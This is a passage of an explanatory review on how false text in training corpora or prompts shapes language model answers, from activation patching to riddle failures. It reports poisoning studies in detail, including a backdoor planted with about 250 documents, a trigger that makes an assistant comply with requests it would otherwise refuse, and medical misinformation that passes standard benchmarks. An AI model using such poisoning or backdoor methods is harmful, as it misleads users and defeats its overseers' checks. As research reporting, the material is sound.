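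The researchers used activation patching to test whether a layer affects the answer, because the logit lens only shows what the layer's output looks like. They recorded the internal numbers of one component while a model processed a prompt, then replaced that component's numbers with the recorded ones while the model processed another prompt. If the answer changed, the component had influenced it. In one variant, they copied the numbers from the clean version of a model into the conflicted version.

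Attention layers are the parts of a network that combine information from different words. Copying the output of the most influential one, which was always among the last few, switched the answer from the second biography's to the first's in 21 to 67 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A more precise method, which amplified only the components that favoured the first answer, switched it in 84 to 99 per cent of cases. The models had therefore kept the first answer after learning the second.

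Pham and colleagues didn't vary the ratio of the two biographies, but their results offer a little evidence about frequency. They patched only the cases in which a conflicted model gave the answer from the second biography. Each of the four models gave that answer for between 486 and 503 of the 1,000 people with conflicting biographies, about half, as expected if it had no preference between two equally common statements.

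Pham and colleagues also tested facts about real subjects, adding texts that gave false answers for some of them. Copying a layer's output then changed the answer in only 14 to 43 per cent of cases. They attribute the lower rate partly to the base models' original training text, which mentioned the real answers an unknown number of times and in unknown contexts. They warn that the logit lens can be unreliable, especially in early layers, and they didn't examine the other main type of component, which earlier research has linked to the recall of facts. Their results don't yet show that every contradiction about mothers would also appear only in the last layers.

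### What the mixtures imply about mothers

A corpus that consistently described mothers as men would contain a coherent falsehood, the kind that Krestnikov's models filtered out least. The false answer to a question about a mother's sex would always be the same, so it would be no harder to learn than the true one. If passages describing mothers as men were as common as passages describing them as women, and a prompt gave no sign of which kind it belonged to, his results suggest that "man" and "woman" would be about equally likely answers. If passages describing mothers as men were a clear majority, the most likely answer would usually be "man".

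If the false passages gave answers as varied as those of the mistaken writers in Abreu and colleagues' experiment, "woman" could remain the most likely answer even if only a fifth of all the passages supported it.

Coherence removes a possible obstacle to the false answer but doesn't make it more common in the text. Krestnikov's models treated the correct rule and the coherent false rule almost alike when the two were equally common, so a model would presumably favour the correct rule about as strongly if that rule, rather than the false one, made up 80 per cent of the text. In ordinary text, mothers are women in the overwhelming majority of passages that mention them. These results suggest that reversed passages would have to become about as common as ordinary ones before a model was equally likely to give either answer.

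Repeating the sentence "A mother is a man" is a weaker kind of reversal, because every other passage about mothers still conflicts with it. In his closest experiment to this, Krestnikov added steps to problems with coherent errors, so that the solutions also had to pass checks from other areas of mathematics. With the checks, the smallest models preferred the correct solution in 70.9 per cent of pairs, up from 47.2 per cent without them. At 86 million parameters, the figure rose from 51.4 to 60.5 per cent. He didn't measure the correct solution's share of the total probability, so some of the gain may come from probability being split among different incorrect solutions. If the effect is real, passages that describe mothers giving birth, call them "she" or refer to them as wives would act as checks on the false sentence, and someone who wanted to reverse the model's answer would have to falsify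 those passages too.

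## How much added false text it takes to change an answer

Researchers who train a model from scratch can set the ratio of true to false text. But false text added to an ordinary corpus is mixed with the true text already there, and even a tenth of a per cent of a 10-trillion-token corpus is 10 billion tokens. A larger corpus gives more protection if false text has to reach a certain share of it to change an answer, but not if a fixed number of documents is enough.

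### Number of documents or share of the corpus

Earlier studies of deliberately corrupted training text assumed that its effect depended on its share of the corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. In their main experiment, a model with the backdoor wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

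They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Each corpus also contained 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed the trigger. They trained each configuration three times, including some with half or twice the usual amount of text, for a total of 72 models.

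The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as noticeable. After the trigger, perplexity rose by more than 200 in all the models. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, so the share fell by a factor of more than 20 without weakening the effect.

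A second experiment used a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and a trigger that switched its output from English to German. Souly and colleagues varied the share of corrupted text from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and whether the trigger worked again depended mainly on how many corrupted documents the model had been trained on. They found the same when they further trained a finished assistant on example answers, with a trigger that made it comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

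### Why 250 documents would not reverse the answer about mothers

The trigger was a rare phrase, and no other text in the corpus showed anything different following it, so the result doesn't show that 250 pages calling mothers men could change what any model says about them. An ideal model gives the false continuation a probability of m/(n + m), where m is the number of false continuations and n is the number of true ones. For the trigger, n is zero, so the probability is 100 per cent, however much other text the corpus contains.

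The situation is different for "A mother is a". Suppose that a small corpus has 5,000 true continuations of these words and that a corpus 20 times as large has 100,000:

| Prompt | Corpus | True continuations | False continuations | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger | Small | 0 | 250 | 100% |
| The trigger | Large | 0 | 250 | 100% |
| "A mother is a" | Small | 5,000 | 250 | 4.8% |
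| "A mother is a" | Large | 100,000 | 250 | 0.2% |

The counts are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend on them. When other text contradicts a false statement, the number of true statements grows with the corpus, so it takes more false ones to change the model's answer. The answer then depends on what share of the relevant text is false.

Souly and colleagues also checked that the backdoor worked only with its trigger. In the language-switching experiment, the models kept writing English when the prompt contained no trigger or only a similar-looking phrase. A similar backdoor could presumably make a model call mothers men when a question includes some odd phrase, without changing its answer to the ordinary question.

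When the researchers continued training on clean text alone, the language switch gradually became less reliable, even though nothing in that text contradicted it. The rate of decline depended on how the corrupted documents had been distributed, but the researchers had too few cases to explain the differences.

The result applies better to facts about obscure people. If only a few pages mention who somebody's mother was, a larger corpus may contain no more of those pages, so the number of false pages needed to change the answer might hardly grow either. That number may not be 250, since that figure comes from testing one kind of backdoor. But the failure with 100 documents shows that a model can need a minimum amount of exposure to new text even when nothing contradicts it.

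### A small share of medical misinformation

False medical claims are a closer comparison because they compete with true ones. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced a small part of the Pile, a widely used training corpus, with medical misinformation and trained models on the result. Replacing 0.001 per cent of the tokens made the models more likely to repeat medical errors. When the replacement text was vaccine misinformation, harmful content increased by 4.8 per cent.

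This very small amount of false text made the models produce harmful statements somewhat more often, but most of what they wrote about medicine didn't change. A thousandth of a per cent of the corpus can be a much larger share of the text about one vaccine. Mothers appear in novels, news reports, court records and family websites, so the same amount of false text would be a far smaller share of the training text about them.

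The corrupted models scored as well as clean ones on the standard tests of medical knowledge. These tests cover a broad field with a limited number of questions, so they can easily miss a few specific falsehoods. A general quiz would probably also fail to detect that a model had learned something false about mothers, unless it included a question about them.

Alber and colleagues proposed checking what a model writes instead of relying on its test scores. Their program extracts medical claims from the text and looks for them in a knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9 per cent of harmful passages. Its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of flagged passages that were harmful, was 85.7 per cent. These figures imply that about one flag in five was a false alarm. The check works only for relations recorded correctly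 in the database.

### Training a model against facts it knew

In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that first gave a correct answer then lost it, which neither of the studies above did. Their small experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. They took 400 real facts for each of five relations, including "mother", and replaced the correct answer in each with a wrong one. For example, "Germany's capital is Berlin" became "Germany's capital is Paris".

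They then trained the model on the false versions in two stages. In the first, it memorised pairs of names joined by a meaningless symbol. In the second, it learned from ordinary questions what the symbol stood for. Before this training, the model had answered 30 per cent of the original questions correctly. For those facts, its answers afterwards were as follows:

| Answers after training | Share of the facts it had known |
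|---|---|
| Only the correct answer | 12.2% |
| Only the false answer | 29.1% |
| Both answers | 37.2% |
| Neither answer | 21.4% |

The false answer therefore appeared for about two thirds of the facts, but the correct one still appeared for about half. Giving both was the most common outcome. Wu and colleagues asked about each relation in ten different wordings, so the two answers may often have been responses to different wordings. Pham and colleagues' models had also kept an earlier answer after learning a conflicting one.

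After training, the model gave the false answer for 55.6 per cent of the facts it hadn't known. This is lower than the figure for known facts, so knowing the correct answer seems to have given no protection against learning the false one. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prior knowledge, because a model probably knows more about famous names and may also learn new things about them more easily.

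We can conclude little about mothers in particular from these figures, because they combine all five relations and none of the ten test questions for "mother" used that word. Some asked who a person's parents were or who "begot" them, so a model could reasonably name the father and be marked as having given neither answer. The false statements were also about particular cases and did not change the meaning of "mother".

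The training included the false versions without the true ones, so it shows how later text can overwrite an earlier answer, but not how many false statements would have been needed if true and false versions had been mixed from the start.

### Measuring how deeply a false fact takes hold

A model that names Paris as Germany's capital may still place the German parliament in Berlin. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed tests of whether an added fact changes more than the answer to one question, which they call belief depth. They use "belief" to mean a pattern of behaviour and internal activity, which leaves open whether a model can believe anything in the way a person does.

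The first group of tests checks whether the model uses a false fact in related reasoning. One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature-related safety rules for a bakery kitchen, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. These tasks don't mention the false fact, but it should affect each answer if the model has absorbed it.

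The second group of tests checks whether the model still accepts the false claim when challenged. The researchers told the model that it had recently learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The third group checks whether the model's internal activity represents the false claim in the same way as true statements.

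Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of giving a false fact to Llama 3.3 70B, an open assistant:

- **Prompting.** They stated the fact in the instructions that the model reads before a conversation, choosing the most convincing of 20 versions.
- **Mechanistic editing.** They used a method called AlphaEdit to change the particular weights that link a subject to an answer, such as cakes to 350°F.
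- **Training on synthetic documents.** They trained the model further on 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other texts, written by another language model, that took the fact for granted.

Mechanistic editing did poorly on nearly all the tests. It could change one statement without changing what it implied, and using more rewordings of each statement didn't consistently help.

Prompting worked much better at first. The model used the false fact in its code and estimates, but it often gave the fact up when the second model argued against it. This may limit the harm from false web pages that an assistant reads during a search, if the user objects. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to strengthen the effect by training models on documents paired with a statement of the fact in the prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but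 the models still gave up the fact under repeated argument more readily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

Of the three methods, only training on synthetic documents usually passed all the tests. The trained models applied the false facts to tasks quite unlike the documents, and in debates they often tried to persuade the other model that it was wrong. They also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

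Extra reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason at length before answering, on six false facts and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F. The model switched between the true and false claims during its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases.

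### Facts that contradict basic knowledge

How well the documents worked depended on how plausible the false fact was. Slocum and colleagues divided their 24 facts into four categories:

| Category | Example | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of countries, in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
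| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Some news reports |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

False facts in the first three categories mostly survived the challenges, but the egregious ones often didn't. The model trained on the false law of gravity, in which the force falls with the cube of the distance instead of the square, used that law to solve physics problems. But it could identify the law as false when the researchers showed it a text making the same claim and asked what was wrong.

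This is the study's most relevant result for the argument about mothers, because "a mother is a man" is at least as implausible as the study's egregious facts. It contradicts the meaning of a common word and everything the model has learned about pregnancy, daughters and wives. If someone trained an existing assistant on thousands of documents that called mothers men, the assistant might well answer "a man" to a direct question. Judging by the gravity example, it might also notice the error immediately in someone else's text.

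The tests of related reasoning would be harder still for such a model. It would have to write "he" in a story about a mother, expect to find men in a maternity ward, and count mothers as men when estimating how many of a school's parents are fathers. To help models adopt each false fact, Slocum and colleagues first wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with supporting evidence and consequences. A similar description of a world in which mothers are men would have to explain who gives birth or change the meaning of "mother".

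The category is only a rough guide. The researchers also measured how much probability the model gave to each false answer before the new training. False facts that started with a very low probability were generally harder to implant, and this measure was a more consistent predictor than asking the model to rate how plausible each fact was. An ordinary model presumably gives "man" a tiny probability when asked what a mother is, although the researchers didn't measure this.

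In several families of open models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, the larger models accepted the false facts as readily as the smaller ones or more so. Among the GPT-4.1 models, the largest also showed the strongest effect. The researchers trained the GPT-4.1 models on example conversations because OpenAI's service doesn't allow training on plain documents.

### How many documents, and how varied

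Slocum and colleagues repeated the training on six of the facts with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The models typically began giving the false answers between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. For the more plausible facts, 10,000 documents were enough for high scores on direct questions, while adding more continued to help with the egregious facts.

Those numbers don't show how much false text it would take to change an answer if the text were scattered through an ordinary corpus, because the documents came after all the model's other training and made up half of the texts in this last stage. The other half were general web pages, few of which would have mentioned baking temperatures or Roman concrete. Most of the recent text on the subject therefore supported the false fact, even though the documents were a tiny part of the model's total training data.

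The variety of the documents mattered as well as their number. In one experiment, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how different they were from each other. Models trained only on paraphrases of a single description gave the false fact in answer to direct questions about as often as models trained on varied documents, but they were much less likely to use it in related tasks. In another experiment, the researchers kept the length of training the same but repeated 2,000 documents many times instead of using 40,000 different ones. This made little difference for plausible false facts, but for one egregious false fact, the share of answers that agreed with it fell from 80 to 50 per cent.

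The first result fits the earlier prediction that many copies of "A mother is a man" would do little to change how a model writes about mothers elsewhere. The second suggests that repeating an absurd claim may be a weak way to change even the model's direct answer.

The apparent source of a claim made hardly any difference. The models learned the false facts equally well when the researchers replaced invented people and institutions in the documents with real, respected ones, or removed all of them. Documents that stated the fact clearly and agreed with one another worked better than vague or inconsistent ones, which agrees with Krestnikov's finding that consistent errors are harder to filter out than scattered ones. The finding about sources is harder to reconcile with the preferences for formal or reliable sources that Li and colleagues and Krasheninnikov and colleagues reported, but those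 effects were modest and appeared in models choosing between competing versions.

The researchers also put a notice at the top of each document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The original model could tell from such a notice that a document was untrustworthy. Training on the documents still implanted the more plausible false claims almost as well as before, and the notice weakened the effect only for the egregious ones. A page that repeats a false claim at length under a warning may therefore still teach the claim, which also makes false statements in a corpus harder to count.

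Another kind of framing did block the effect. The researchers trained the model on conversations with instructions to pretend that the false claim was true. When they removed those instructions, the model went back to the correct answers. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. Comic or fictional text about male mothers might have a similarly limited effect if the model can recognize it as comedy or fiction.

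### Whether the model still represents the answer as false

A model could give a false answer while its internal activations still represent the answer as false. Researchers look for this with truth probes, like those Joshi and colleagues used, which are classifiers trained on these activations to tell true statements from false ones.

Slocum and colleagues trained such a probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied it to the implanted facts. After the model was trained on synthetic documents, the probe usually classified the false statement as true and the correct one as false, except for the most egregious facts. This suggests that a model that has absorbed a plausible falsehood no longer represents the correct fact as true internally.

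However, the probe gave similar results for models that were only given the false fact in a prompt, and those models often abandoned it when challenged. A result of "true" can therefore reflect what the model is assuming in the current conversation, which may not last. A probe might also partly track how often a claim appears in the training text instead of whether it is true, as the signal in Ravfogel and colleagues' small models seems to have done.

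The researchers then tried a stricter test. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also tested 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones on all but one of these 60 subjects, then tested it on the one left out. The probe's training data included other implanted falsehoods, so it could learn whatever they had in common. It identified most of the false facts, but failed on all those about events after the model's training data ended and on three of the five about earlier events.

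This suggests that models represent most implanted falsehoods slightly differently from genuine knowledge, but not necessarily that they disbelieve them. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" and "unprecedented" far more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that style. The researchers found that it relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical situations and to how normal a text is. They had included implanted true facts to prevent such shortcuts, since a probe that reacted only to synthetic text would have misclassified those facts, but some shortcuts may have remained.

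If an assistant learned from added documents to answer that a mother is a man, a truth probe would probably still classify the statement as false, as it did with the most egregious false claims, because the model had already been trained on a great deal of text about women who are mothers. A model trained from the beginning on text that treated mothers as men would not have that earlier training, so there would be little reason to expect a probe to find the correct answer in it.

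## Familiar text against facts stated in the question

The surgeon riddle, mentioned earlier, is the best-known case in which familiar text leads a model to ignore a fact stated in the question.

### The surgeon riddle

In the usual version, a car crash kills a man and injures his son. At the hospital, the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son, and the listener has to explain how this is possible. The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deflating Deflationism* that the surgeon could just as well be the boy's other father, but that models reliably answer "mother".

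They add that models still give this answer when the question rules it out, citing 2024 examples from the prompt engineer Riley Goodside. In some altered versions, the parent who dies is the boy's mother, and in others the question stresses that the surgeon is a man.

One of Goodside's versions has no crash. An "emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father" says he can't operate on his own son, and the question is how this is possible. There is nothing to explain, because their relationship is already stated in the question. Yet in one shared conversation, Mistral AI's assistant, Le Chat, replied that the surgeon was the boy's mother. It added that the riddle challenges the assumption that a surgeon must be male, although the user had just described this surgeon as male.

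Claude Sonnet 4 made a different mistake when the blogger simonw (2025) gave it the same question in May 2025 (*Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*). It answered that the boy must have two fathers. That answer accepts the stated fact, and a boy can have two fathers, but nothing in the question requires a second one. The model seems to have carried over the expectation of a twist from the original riddle, but not the word "mother".

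Anthropic had apparently seen this kind of error before. Its standing instructions for an earlier model, Claude 3.7, told the model to quote every premise of a classic puzzle word for word before answering, in case the puzzle was a new variant. Anthropic left this instruction out for Claude 4. When simonw restored it, Claude Sonnet 4 still needed a lot of prompting to recognize that there was no riddle.

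These are single conversations, so they don't show how often models fail. In *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning*, Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested altered puzzles more systematically. The puzzles included an altered "Surgeon's Dilemma", according to The Brighter Side's *AI fails at ethical reasoning in medical scenarios, study finds*. In a passage that Mind Matters (2025) quotes, Soffer and colleagues say that they asked seven models each question ten times, and that models often gave the "expected" answer instead of adapting to the details. They suggest that patterns in the training data may contribute to this.

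The answer "his mother" is wrong about the surgeon, whom the question had described as a man and a father. This is a different error about family relationships from the one in the argument about mothers. Le Chat's explanation relied on mothers being women, as the riddle's usual solution does. A model that had learned that mothers are men would have had no reason to bring up assumptions about male surgeons.

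### Thirty riddles and their altered twins

To connect errors like this with training text, researchers need a measure of how familiar each riddle is to a model. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) came close to providing one. The researchers collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so the answer is simply that one night has passed.

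The set includes a riddle about parents, though not the surgeon riddle. In the familiar version, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and get one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version, they catch four fish and still get one each, so there must be four people. A model that still answers "grandfather, father and son" has given the solution to the familiar version, which accounts for only three of the four fish.

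Fascendini and colleagues put all 60 questions to nine models ten times each. They asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, and did not use modes in which a model reasons at length before answering. Another language model marked the replies, and its marks agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 240. On average, the models solved 84.9 per cent of the genuine riddles and 50.7 per cent of the altered ones.

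The researchers also tested how well the models had memorised the riddles. They gave each model the first 40 per cent of a riddle's words and asked it to continue word for word. The results were as follows:

| Model | Riddles continued almost word for word | Genuine riddles solved | Altered riddles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
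| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Models that had memorised more riddles generally solved more of the genuine ones. The researchers then scored each continuation for individual riddles by its similarity to the original. When this score was one standard deviation higher, the model's odds of solving the genuine riddle were 1.43 times as high, and its odds of solving the altered twin were 0.76 times as high. For a model with an even chance on both, this would mean a 59 per cent chance on the genuine riddle and a 43 per cent chance on the altered one.

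This is the best evidence so far that familiar text competes with facts in the question. It is indirect evidence about frequency, because Fascendini and colleagues measured what the models could recite and did not count copies of each riddle in a training corpus. Recitation and frequency are probably related, since all nine models could continue the riddle about an echo that speaks without a mouth, which is widely copied online, and there were other riddles that none of them could continue.

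A model that has memorised a riddle can still solve an altered version, though. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each recite 43 per cent of the riddles, but Claude solved about a third of the altered versions while Gemini solved 86 per cent. The researchers estimated that Claude looked for a trick in 77.8 per cent of its replies to altered riddles, compared with 3.4 per cent for Gemini. They can't explain the difference because neither company publishes enough about how it trains its models.

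Wrong answers in this study also don't always contradict the question. In one riddle, five people each take an egg from a basket of six, which leaves one egg. A model that replies that the last person took the basket with the egg in it has added a needless story, but one consistent with the question. Other answers do contradict the question, such as "fire" for a riddle about a thing that thrives on water. Fascendini and colleagues found that 90.8 per cent of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick, but that figure covers both kinds of error. The altered surgeon riddle is a clearer case than many of theirs, because the answer "his mother" can't be true of a man who is the boy's father.

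The best prediction depends on the texts that resemble the prompt, and nearly every text that opens like a riddle has a trick. Fascendini and colleagues accept that expecting a trick may therefore be a rational inference from the training data, but say that this doesn't change their conclusion, because the model still hasn't checked whether the question needs one. The inference explains why training would produce the error, but the answer is still wrong about the particular surgeon the user asked about.

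There seems to be no reliable published test of how the strongest models of late 2026 answer the altered surgeon riddle. People post both right and wrong answers that assistants give to such versions, but they choose which conversations to post. The altered riddle has also circulated since 2024, so newer training text may include it along with explanations of the catch, and a model could then answer correctly from memory. A good test would have to use fresh alterations, as Fascendini and colleagues did, and let the models reason before answering.

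### Whether people make the same mistake

Grzankowski and colleagues quote a user who took such failures as proof that AI is still at the stage of "pure regurgitation". They reply that people make similar slips, such as the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", without noticing that it was Noah who built the Ark. Early or smaller language models often gave the same answer. In the view of Grzankowski and colleagues, both the surgeon riddle and the Moses question trigger a learned answer too quickly. They think we should be careful about what we conclude from the surgeon riddle, because nobody concludes from the Moses illusion that people can't tell Moses from Noah.

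The human results in *The Riddle Riddle* seem to count against this comparison. Fascendini and colleagues gave 100 adults three genuine and three altered riddles each, with no time limit. People solved 50.5 per cent of the genuine riddles and 80.5 per cent of the altered ones, whereas the models did better on the genuine ones. People looked for a trick in 11.6 per cent of their answers to altered riddles, compared with 49.7 per cent for the models.

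But the people in this experiment mostly didn't know the riddles. The researchers excluded the eight answers, out of 600, from participants who had seen the riddle before. The Moses illusion depends on knowing the story of the Ark so well that the answer comes without effort, and a person who has never heard the riddle about the cowboy and his horse has no such answer. The results therefore show that people read an unfamiliar question literally. They don't show how people who know a riddle by heart would do on an altered version, as the models had to do with the better-memorised riddles. Researchers could test this by teaching people the riddles a week beforehand.

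Familiarity probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5 397B could recite very few of the riddles, yet they solved only about half of the altered ones. But recitation is a strict test of familiarity, since a model may know a riddle's answer without being able to reproduce its wording. Qwen3.5 produced close paraphrases of many riddles that it couldn't continue exactly.

*Decoding Stumpers* (Goldstein, Havin and colleagues, 2023) used 76 riddles of a kind for which most people can't think of any answer, including the surgeon riddle. People solved 38 per cent, and the chat models of the time, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, solved 58 per cent. The models' score fell to 43 per cent on versions with different names and wording, though the researchers hadn't tested whether people found those versions equally hard.

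Goldstein and colleagues then showed people and models each riddle with a right and a wrong solution and asked which was right. People who had solved the riddle always chose correctly, and those who hadn't did so 64 per cent of the time. Most of the models did worse than chance, although one of the older ones, Davinci-3, chose correctly 70 per cent of the time. So in 2023, models could often produce a solution that they couldn't recognise as correct, as one would expect if they were recalling many of the solutions. All these models are now obsolete.

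The comparison with people seems to establish Grzankowski and colleagues' limited point that answering "his mother" to the altered riddle doesn't show that a model lacks the concept of a father. A learned answer can keep the model from using knowledge that it would use elsewhere. The researchers don't claim that people get this riddle wrong as easily as models do, and the available results suggest that people don't.

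### A prompt that contradicts a remembered fact

In the altered riddle, the memorized answer belongs to a different question. Researchers can set up a more direct conflict by stating something false and then asking about it. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked what the capital of Poland is. A model can answer "London" from the prompt or "Warsaw" from memory.

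When a prompt contradicts a model's training data, either one may be right. A user who mentions that a company has moved its headquarters wants the model to use the new information, but the same user wouldn't want it to accept false claims from a dishonest web page. In the surgeon riddle, though, the user decides who the surgeon is, so the prompt can't be wrong about him.

Yu and colleagues made 62,992 prompts by pairing 248 countries with other countries' capitals. They tested two families of small models, Pythia and GPT-2, and counted how often each country and city appears in the Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia. The more often a country appeared there, the more likely the models were to answer with its real capital. The models were also less likely to repeat the false capital in the prompt if it was a common name such as Beijing than if it was a rare one such as Palikir, the capital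 of Micronesia.

That second result is a little surprising, because GPT-J had tended to name familiar places when it got a question wrong. The country a common city belongs to is also well known, which may make a model less likely to follow a statement like "The capital of Poland is Beijing", but Yu and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

Among the models tested, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters, larger ones relied more on memory. As model size increased, models first kept giving the memorized capitals of the most frequently mentioned countries, then those of rarer ones. Frequent repetition of a fact in training text, such as Poland's capital, therefore protects the correct answer against one false sentence in the prompt. The same mechanism can make a model ignore a true statement about a surgeon.

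Yu and colleagues also found that one of Pythia-1.4B's 384 attention heads, the smaller units that make up its attention layers, pushed the model's output towards remembered capitals. When they reversed and weakened that head's contribution, the share of answers that used the false city rose to 88 per cent, and the share that used the remembered one fell to 4 per cent. Making the model rely more on memory was harder. Later work found that such heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly, so a single head is unlikely to control the choice in general.

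### Size, frequency, post-training and phrasing

In *Memory vs. Context*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the experiment with 31 models, including much newer ones with up to 32 billion parameters. They also added questions about athletes' sports, books' authors, companies' founders and headquarters, and countries' official languages.

Larger models again gave more remembered answers, although the strength of the effect varied between model families. Part of the effect arose because smaller models didn't know some of the answers. When the researchers asked the questions without any false statement, the smaller models couldn't name the author of a single book on the list, so they had no correct answer to give instead of the false one in the prompt. Nearly all models above 1.4 billion parameters knew most capitals and official languages, so false statements about these conflicted with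 what the models had learned.

The effect of frequency was less consistent. Models clearly answered from memory more often about frequently mentioned countries in 17 of the 31 cases, but two of the largest models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, showed no such effect. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare facts so firmly that frequency stops mattering. They acknowledge that they measured frequency in a general sample of text because the Qwen3 corpus isn't public.

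Their own figures suggest a third explanation for the missing correlation. With the standard wording, Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital in 0.0 per cent of a sample of prompts and Qwen3-32B in 2.1 per cent. If a model almost always repeats the false city, it gives too few remembered answers for frequency to have a visible effect. The missing correlation may then be weak evidence of how firmly these models store rare facts.

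Post-training changed the balance a great deal, but in no consistent direction. The table gives the change in the share of remembered answers compared with the corresponding base models, in percentage points:

| Questions | Qwen3 | Ministral-3 Instruct | Ministral-3 Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | −10.0 | +41.4 | −13.8 |
| Books' authors | −11.4 | +38.0 | +4.5 |
| Official languages | −31.8 | +10.0 | −18.1 |
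| All six types | −12.7 | +20.9 | −5.0 |

Post-training doesn't reliably make a model rely more on the prompt or more on its memory. The two kinds of Ministral-3 share base models, but after post-training one relied on memory much more and the other slightly less.

Phrasing mattered more than any of this. For example, after reading that the capital of Poland is London, models either answered a question or completed a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital in the question format, but gave it for 95.0 per cent of prompts in the "of course" format. The false statement and the model's weights were the same in both cases. Perhaps people write "of course" before well-known facts, so the phrase makes training text about the real Poland a better guide to the next words.

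Changing the false statement also had large effects. Pythia models of every size favoured the false city in 85 to 97 per cent of cases when the statement appeared twice instead of once. Repetition in a prompt evidently has a far stronger effect than repetition in training, where Slocum and colleagues typically needed thousands of documents. All 31 models also gave more false answers with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating on the false claim than with the bare sentence.

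Stating in the prompt that the capital of Poland is *not* London shifted the largest Pythia model strongly towards Warsaw but hardly changed the smallest. For a small enough model, the presence of the word "London" seems to matter more than the meaning of the sentence.

Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model plain text to complete, without the formatting that marks a user's message to an assistant, and usually allowed only ten tokens for the answer. This kept the comparison fair but gave the reasoning models no chance to reason. An assistant that can reason first might point out that London isn't in Poland, a reply that fits neither of the two answers the researchers counted.

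The six types of question are all about particular facts, and none concerns families. Nobody in these studies told a model that a mother is a man and then asked it what a mother is. Judging by the results for phrasing, the model might well answer "a man" in one format and "a woman" in another. It would also answer "a man" only while the false statement was in the prompt, because reading a prompt doesn't change a model's weights.

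## False claims on the live web and the answers of deployed assistants

When an assistant retrieves a web page, a false statement on it can affect the answer in the same way as the false capitals in those experiments, even though the user never typed it. The page may also end up in a later model's training data.

### Two routes from a web page to an answer

A false claim on a web page can take months to reach users through training. A developer's crawler has to copy the page, and the developer then has to filter the collected text, train a model on what remains and release it. Whether the model learns the claim also depends on the other text in the corpus about the same subject. If the model learns it, deleting the page afterwards does not remove the claim from the model.

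A false claim published on the web can reach an assistant through retrieval in less than a day. Once a search engine has indexed the page, the assistant can find it for any user who asks a relevant question. The claim then competes with what the model learned in training and with the few other pages in the search results. The claim's frequency across the web matters only if it affects those results.

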